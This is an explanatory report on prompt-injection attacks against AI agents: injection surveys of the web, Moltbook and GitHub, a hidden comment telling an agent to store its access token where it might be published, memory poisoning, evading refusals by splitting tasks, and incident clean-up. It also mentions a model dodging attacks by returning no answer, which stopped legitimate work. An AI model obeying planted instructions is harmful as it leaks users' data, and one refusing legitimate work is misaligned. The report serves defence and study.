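The joint guidance is more useful to somebody building an agent, because it covers identity, delegation and tools in detail. For example, it recommends checking an agent's authority at each request instead of once at startup, a principle called complete mediation. But it contains more than 100 recommendations and doesn't rank them, so a small company gets little help deciding where to start. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) followed with advice that included ways to interrupt or halt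 agents.

Its most restrictive advice is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive, and should avoid giving them "broad or unrestricted access". The office manager's assistant would not qualify, because her inbox contains contracts and password resets. Followed literally, the advice would rule out many products that AI companies now sell.

ETSI's standard is easier to audit, because a company either has a tested incident plan or doesn't. But it leaves more room for weak compliance elsewhere. A company could log everything its agent does, never look at the logs and still meet the requirement.

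NIST's advice on agents is less complete. Its main catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, is mandatory for US federal agencies and voluntary for most companies. NIST is writing overlays, which adapt the catalogue to particular uses. In May 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) listed only one related publication, a March 2025 classification of attacks. In August, NIST still described the overlays for single agents and groups of agents as proposed.

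Two other NIST projects began in February 2026. One is a programme to develop technical standards for agents, reported in SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). The other, proposed by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*, would demonstrate how existing identity standards could work for agents. NIST took comments on the draft proposal until April.

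There is little evidence that companies follow any of this. Estonia's version of ETSI's standard took effect on 31 December 2025, and iTeh Standards' *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026) records Slovenia's version the following month. But ETSI had set a deadline of 30 September 2026 for national standards bodies to publish or endorse the standard, so their adoption doesn't show that any company has changed how it runs its AI systems. The drop in reachable OpenClaw gateways is more direct evidence of changed behaviour, but it came before the joint guidance appeared, and CyberDesserts attributes it to publicity about exposed machines.

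## How common are real attacks, and how are they detected and cleaned up?

How much a company should spend on these protections depends partly on how often attackers try to hijack AI systems and how often they succeed. Nobody has a good overall figure for either. Researchers can search public pages for planted instructions, but they can't search private mailboxes. Finding an instruction also doesn't show that any AI system obeyed it.

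### Searches for planted text

The highest rates come from Moltbook, the social network for agents whose database Wiz found open. In *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem*, Riegler and Gautam (2026) analysed 19,802 posts from 28 to 31 January 2026 and found that 506, or 2.6%, contained instructions aimed at the agents reading them. One account wrote 60 of these, nearly all identical, asking agents to upvote the post and follow another account, which is closer to spam than to theft. The researchers did not separate malicious posts from jokes and tests, so 2.6% is not the share that was malicious.

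*Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild*, a study of 137,014 items from Moltbook, put the rate of prompt injection at 10.07%. The fourfold difference between estimates for the same site suggests that the result depends heavily on the sample and on what counts as an injection. Riegler says in Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale* that the most manipulative agents were following people's instructions, not scheming by themselves.

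Planted text is far rarer on the ordinary web. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 typical phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They then checked the matches, partly by hand, to remove articles and tutorials about prompt injection. This left injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. Two other search services brought the total to 15,387 injections, which had very different purposes:

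| Purpose | Injections | Typical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | Produce random numbers or endless text |
| Protect content | 4,093 | Don't train on this page |
| Expose AI visitors | 3,096 | Include a certain word in the reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | Ignore earlier instructions and do something else |
| Promote something | 1,521 | Recommend this product or job applicant |
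| Steal data | 13 | Reveal hidden instructions or secrets |

Some injections appear in more than one row. The malicious share depends on what counts as malicious. More than half of the injections were meant to disrupt an AI system, often to annoy companies that copy websites without permission. Only 13 were meant to steal data, and another 157 contained destructive commands, such as one to delete a database. Together, these last two groups make up about 1% of the injections.

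Google scanned several monthly versions of Common Crawl, each with two to three billion pages, and published its results in April 2026. It searched for known prompt injection phrases, used its Gemini model to judge the intent of each match, and had people review the results. Most of the injections were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to promote a business, or attempts to keep AI systems away. A small number were meant to steal data or delete files, and most of those looked like experiments. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no totals, so the number of additional cases could be small.

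In March 2026 Unit 42 reported a larger share of malicious injections, using data from its company's security products. It classed 14.2% of the injections as attempts to destroy data, and at least another 20% as attempts to promote scam sites, trigger payments or get harmful content past an AI moderator. It did not say how many injections it had examined. It also ranked their severity by the action requested, so an instruction to delete a database counted as critical even if no agent that read the page had access to one. A company that looks for malicious websites will also find a larger malicious share than one that samples the whole web.

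Neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint, which ran its own scan, found sophisticated coordinated campaigns, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Forcepoint thought that identical wording on several sites pointed to organised tools. Forcepoint may be right, but Khodayari and colleagues found one template 1,463 times on two hosts, so repetition can also come from a single site owner.

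### Hidden text on GitHub

GitHub is a more attractive target, because coding agents there often hold valuable credentials and anyone with an account can write to them. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched 142.7 million bug reports, proposed code changes and comments for text inside HTML comments, which GitHub doesn't display but an agent usually receives. After two AI models filtered the results and the researchers removed text copied from projects' standard forms, people reviewed the remaining 5,251 items.

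They found 2,281 items with hidden text meant for AI systems, of which 43 (2%) were attacks. Two-thirds of the items were notes that projects had left for their own agents. The rest mostly set limits on what an agent could do or told it how to write. Hidden text became more than twice as common between June and September 2026, but the growth came from projects' own notes, not attacks.

The attacks were rare, about one in 3.3 million items, but well aimed. Nineteen tried to steal an agent's credentials, and nineteen targeted projects run by large technology companies such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In one, a bug report about Google's Gemini CLI contained a hidden message for the agent that looks for duplicate reports. The message named the agent's real command tool and instructed the agent to store a disguised copy of its access token where a later step might publish it. The attacker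 must have read the project's configuration first.

Nakibly and Babo left out 11 tests that were clearly harmless. They kept six attacks that sent data to services popular with security researchers, because criminals can use the same services and the victim can't tell the difference. The study covers only hidden text, so the true number of attacks on GitHub is higher.

### From attempts to harm

Nakibly and Babo tested whether the 43 attacks could work by replaying them against five models with imitation tools. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, carried out all or part of eight (19%). The other four models carried out none, although Claude Opus 5.5 often avoided them by returning no answer, which also stopped the legitimate job. The researchers ran each attack only once per model, so they could easily have missed an attack that works one time in ten. None of the attacks worked when they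 removed the invisible comments.

Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise pages that contained injected instructions. The smaller models followed these up to 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text. Compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure, which helps a model recognise that an instruction comes from a header or a comment.

Agents act on strangers' posts outside the laboratory. The Decoder's *Moltbook the thriving social network for AI agents* reports that the security company Zenity posted links to its own website on Moltbook, and more than 1,000 agent endpoints visited within a week. Zenity only counted the visits, so the test showed that posts can influence agents but caused no harm.

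Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) provides clear evidence of harm. A Russian-speaking criminal planted instructions in an AI company's automated testing system, which then exposed its credentials, including keys for several AI providers. The criminal used the stolen keys to continue the attack and tried similar methods on about thirty AI companies in four days. Other attackers used prompt injection to steal keys from services that resell access to models.

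These attacks went directly to the victims' systems, so a scan of the public web would not have found them. Someone who wants to rob the office manager will email her assistant rather than put up a web page and wait for the assistant to read it. The scans show that most planted text on public pages is harmless, but they don't show that serious attacks are as rare elsewhere.

### When the customer is the attacker

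Most of Anthropic's September 2026 report is about a different problem, in which customers use Claude against other people. It covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and weapons software. Anthropic chose the most notable cases and says they are not typical, so they don't show how common such abuse is.

The customers included commercial surveillance vendors. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account it linked to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, which public sources describe as an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence company. The user gave Claude batches of about 25 social media posts and had it estimate each writer's location, demographic group and politics. The targets were in Iran and the Persian Gulf region. In 2023 the journalism network Forbidden Stories had described a leaked S2T brochure that also offered fake accounts,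 phishing and access to people's devices. Anthropic found the project at a pilot stage and saw no evidence that anyone had used those additional services on real targets.

Other customers built spyware more directly. One of two units linked to Iranian security agencies used Claude to make a browser extension that was disguised as a prayer-times tool and collected the identities of social media users.

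Anthropic found many of the accounts through internal investigations, which draw on signals its systems detect in customers' activity. It also received tips. The research project All Eyes on Wagner helped it find a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI pointed it to fake grassroots posts in Kenya. Finding one account can lead to others that share the same infrastructure.

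Attackers can make themselves harder to detect by splitting up their work or using stolen keys. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian malware developer, but the safeguards worked less consistently once the developer split the project into small, ordinary-looking programming tasks. A lone hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties using keys stolen from other customers, so the activity appeared to come from those customers.

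A provider can see only what reaches its own models. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Anthropic closed the consultant's account, which ended Claude's help with the design, but the platform kept running because it uses local models. If an attacker uses only open-weight models, no provider sees any of the work, and investigators have to rely on evidence such as network traffic, malware and victims' reports.

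### Deciding what to look for

A company that runs an agent can't watch for everything, so it should begin with a threat model, which lists what an attacker might want, how they could get it, and what should stop them.

MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of ways to attack AI systems. It includes prompt self-replication, the technique behind text-based worms, and gives Morris II as an example. PromptRiskDB's public copy of the entry, *LLM Prompt Self-Replication*, lists three defences: filters on what the model reads and writes, written guidelines for the model, and training. It doesn't mention a sandbox, although a sandbox stopped AgentWorm in every test and written rules did not. ATLAS is therefore more useful for finding threats than for choosing defences.

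OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, has a top-ten list for applications built on language models and another for agents. The first includes prompt injection and "excessive agency", which means giving a system more power than its job requires. The list for agents adds poisoned memory and insecure communication between agents. Applied to the office manager's original assistant, these entries suggest some specific things to watch:

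| Threat | How it could happen | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | A stranger's email enters the context window | A search or message that her request doesn't explain |
| Excessive agency | The assistant can write to any address | A first message to an unfamiliar address |
| Poisoned memory | The assistant saves a note after reading outside mail | A new note she didn't ask for |
| Self-replication | A reply quotes the hidden instructions | The same passage in an incoming email and several replies |

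### Logging and detection

An ordinary mail log would record that the assistant sent a message under the manager's name, but not why. To investigate an attack, the company needs to record each tool call together with the text that was in the context window at the time. A useful entry includes:

- the tool, its inputs and its result
- the time, the session and the key that the agent used
- the source of every email, page, note and skill in the window, with a copy of the raw text
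- any approval the manager gave

Such a log can't prove which text caused an action, but it can narrow the search from thousands of emails to the few dozen the assistant had read. The log needs the raw text because the version on the manager's screen may leave out the hidden part. Few people should have access to the log because it will contain confidential mail, and the assistant should not be able to edit it.

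Searching these records for suspicious wording produces many false alarms, as scanning skills does. Of the items that reached human review in the GitHub study, the second AI filter had labelled 1,019 as attacks, but only 32 were. The filter also put 11 real attacks in the wrong category. Fixed descriptions of known malware can also fail to catch attacks. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes a Russian-aligned group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and rewrote it if they had.

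Unusual actions are often easier to recognise. If the manager asked which emails need an answer, the assistant has no reason to look for a password reset, even if a planted email politely asks it to. The company can also place a decoy in her mailbox, such as a fake password that no honest user needs. Any attempt to use it is a strong sign of a break-in.

The software needs to stop some actions, not just record them. An alert the next morning comes too late if the assistant has already sent a password reset to a thief. The software could hold the first message to a new address until the user approves it, but let the assistant save drafts without asking, so that approval requests stay rare.

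### Cleaning up the email assistant

Suppose a planted email reaches a manager's AI assistant on Monday. The assistant saves a note to forward password resets to an outside address and quote the planted email in every reply. The note is worded as one of the manager's preferences. On Thursday, the manager notices the address in her sent mail and restarts the assistant.

Restarting empties the context window, but the software loads the note again on Friday morning and the attack continues. Deleting the note isn't enough either, because the email is still in her inbox and the assistant may save the same note the next time it reads that email. Zenity demonstrated a similar problem in OpenClaw. LLRX's *Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026) reports that a poisoned context file could keep leaking data or running commands after the original malicious input was gone.

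| What the attack left behind | Effect of a restart | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the context window | Gone | The restart |
| The planted note | Loads again | Deleting it or restoring older notes |
| The email, and copies in sent mail | Assistant can read them again | Moving them where the assistant can't read them |
| Stolen passwords and keys | Still work | Changing the passwords and cancelling the keys |
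| Copies in suppliers' inboxes | Can infect their assistants | Warning the suppliers |

A proper clean-up has to deal with all of these before the assistant goes back to work.

1. **Stop the assistant and keep the evidence.** The company turns off the assistant's tools and any scheduled tasks. It copies the notes, logs and suspicious emails before anyone deletes them.
2. **Revoke access.** It cancels the assistant's keys at the mail server and the AI provider. It changes the password of every account whose reset message the assistant forwarded and signs out everyone who is logged in. It also looks for keys, devices and forwarding rules that the thief may have added. Anthropic reports that criminals create new credentials so that their access survives when a victim replaces the old ones.
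3. **Find the beginning.** The log shows when the note first appeared and which emails were in the window. The company then checks everything the assistant did in later sessions, since the note was present in all of them.
4. **Remove every copy.** It isolates the email and deletes the note, along with any other notes saved since Monday that the manager can't account for. It compares startup files and skills with their recorded fingerprints.
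5. **Restore from before the attack.** If the company makes a backup every night, Sunday's is the last clean one. Wednesday's already contains the planted note. The company should restore only the notes and damaged files, because restoring the whole mailbox would erase four days of genuine mail.
6. **Test before reconnecting.** The company runs the usual morning request on a copy of the mailbox with sending turned off and new, limited keys. It also changes the design so that the assistant can't save notes after reading outside mail. Otherwise the next planted email could start the whole process again.

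Even an old backup may not be safe. The hacktivist who attacked European political parties also tampered with a victim's backups, and Anthropic thinks the hacktivist did this to reinfect the victim after a restore. It is safer to inspect the restored notes before the assistant loads them.

People also tend to overlook the original text. When Nakibly and Babo checked on 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 GitHub attacks were still online and intact. Some were in closed bug reports, which agents can still read because closing a report doesn't delete it.

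The company can clean its own assistant but not its suppliers' assistants. If a supplier's infected assistant replies with another copy of the worm, it could reinfect the manager's assistant. The warning to suppliers should describe the email without quoting the planted instructions, because their assistants may read the warning too.

### Is a successful injection a vulnerability?

Once the company knows how the attack worked, it should report the attack, but software makers disagree about what counts as a vulnerability. OpenAI first treated Rehberger's false memories in ChatGPT as a model safety issue. Microsoft gave EchoLeak a CVE number and fixed it like any other security flaw. How a software maker classifies a report can determine which team handles it, whether the researcher gets paid, and whether other customers hear about the problem.

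A sensible test for a security flaw is whether outside text can make the assistant do something the text's author should not be able to do. If a stranger's email can make the assistant save a permanent note or send out a private message, the application has a security flaw, whichever model it uses. An email that only leads to a silly summary is a case of the model making a mistake.

It can also be hard to tell a researcher from an attacker. Several of the GitHub attacks targeted projects that pay rewards for reported flaws. One criminal in Anthropic's report broke into and extorted two companies, and claimed to have collected such rewards from them, of $2,000 and $5,000.

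It is also hard to tell when a flaw is fixed. An ordinary bug usually recurs under the same conditions, so a developer can repeat the steps to check that it is gone. But an injection may work on only one attempt in ten, so a few failed attempts are little evidence that the flaw is fixed.

Suppose a developer retrains the model and then sees the attack fail 20 times in a row. If the attempts are independent, an attack that works on 14% of attempts would still have about a 5% chance of failing all 20. To have the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, the developer would need about 300 failures in a row. Even then, the result would apply only to that wording and that version of the model.

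A useful report of an attack should give the model version, the date, and the number of attempts and successes. The developer's reply should say what has changed, because training makes an attack less likely, while a rule that stops the assistant from saving notes after it reads outside mail can block one route completely. OpenAI's fix for SpAIware closed a route for leaking data, but outside text could still write to the assistant's memory.

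Responsibility is usually divided between three parties. The model's maker can train it to resist this kind of email, which helps every product that uses the model, but slowly and imperfectly. If the model is open-weight, the maker can publish a better version but can't make anyone install it. The company that built the assistant can change what outside text can do. The operator, here the manager's company, can cancel its own keys, clean its notes and warn its suppliers. A report sent to only one of the three may leave the others unaware.

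Removing HTML comments before agents read GitHub pages stopped every attack in the replay test, and one platform already does this. But it would also delete the notes that projects' own agents use to coordinate, and these notes were 35 times as common as attacks.

### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes some of this reporting a legal duty. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of software and connected devices have had to report any vulnerability in their products that they know attackers are exploiting. They must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. For severe security incidents that affect a product, the first two deadlines are the same, and the final report is due within a month of the notification. The duty also covers products already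 on the market.

The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, which need not be a coding error. An injection flaw that lets strangers steal email through an assistant could qualify, though a maker might argue that a model's occasional mistake does not. The Act may not apply if the assistant is purely an online service and not part of a product. Most of its other requirements, including secure default settings and security updates, begin on 11 December 2027.

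The AI Act places its main security duties on companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models. Since August 2025, these companies have had to test their models against attacks, protect them from theft and tampering, and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026. The Act limits "serious incidents" to harm such as death, major property damage or disruption of critical infrastructure, so the theft of one office manager's password reset would probably not count.

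The AI Act also has cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. These requirements were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind. Hiring software is a real target, since Khodayari and colleagues found 48 hidden instructions that promoted job candidates. An ordinary email assistant is unlikely to count as high-risk.

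Neither law requires much of the manager's company, which only uses the assistant. Its most urgent duty probably comes from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. If the stolen mail contained personal data, the company must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The company can judge that risk much more easily if its log shows which messages the assistant read and where it sent them.
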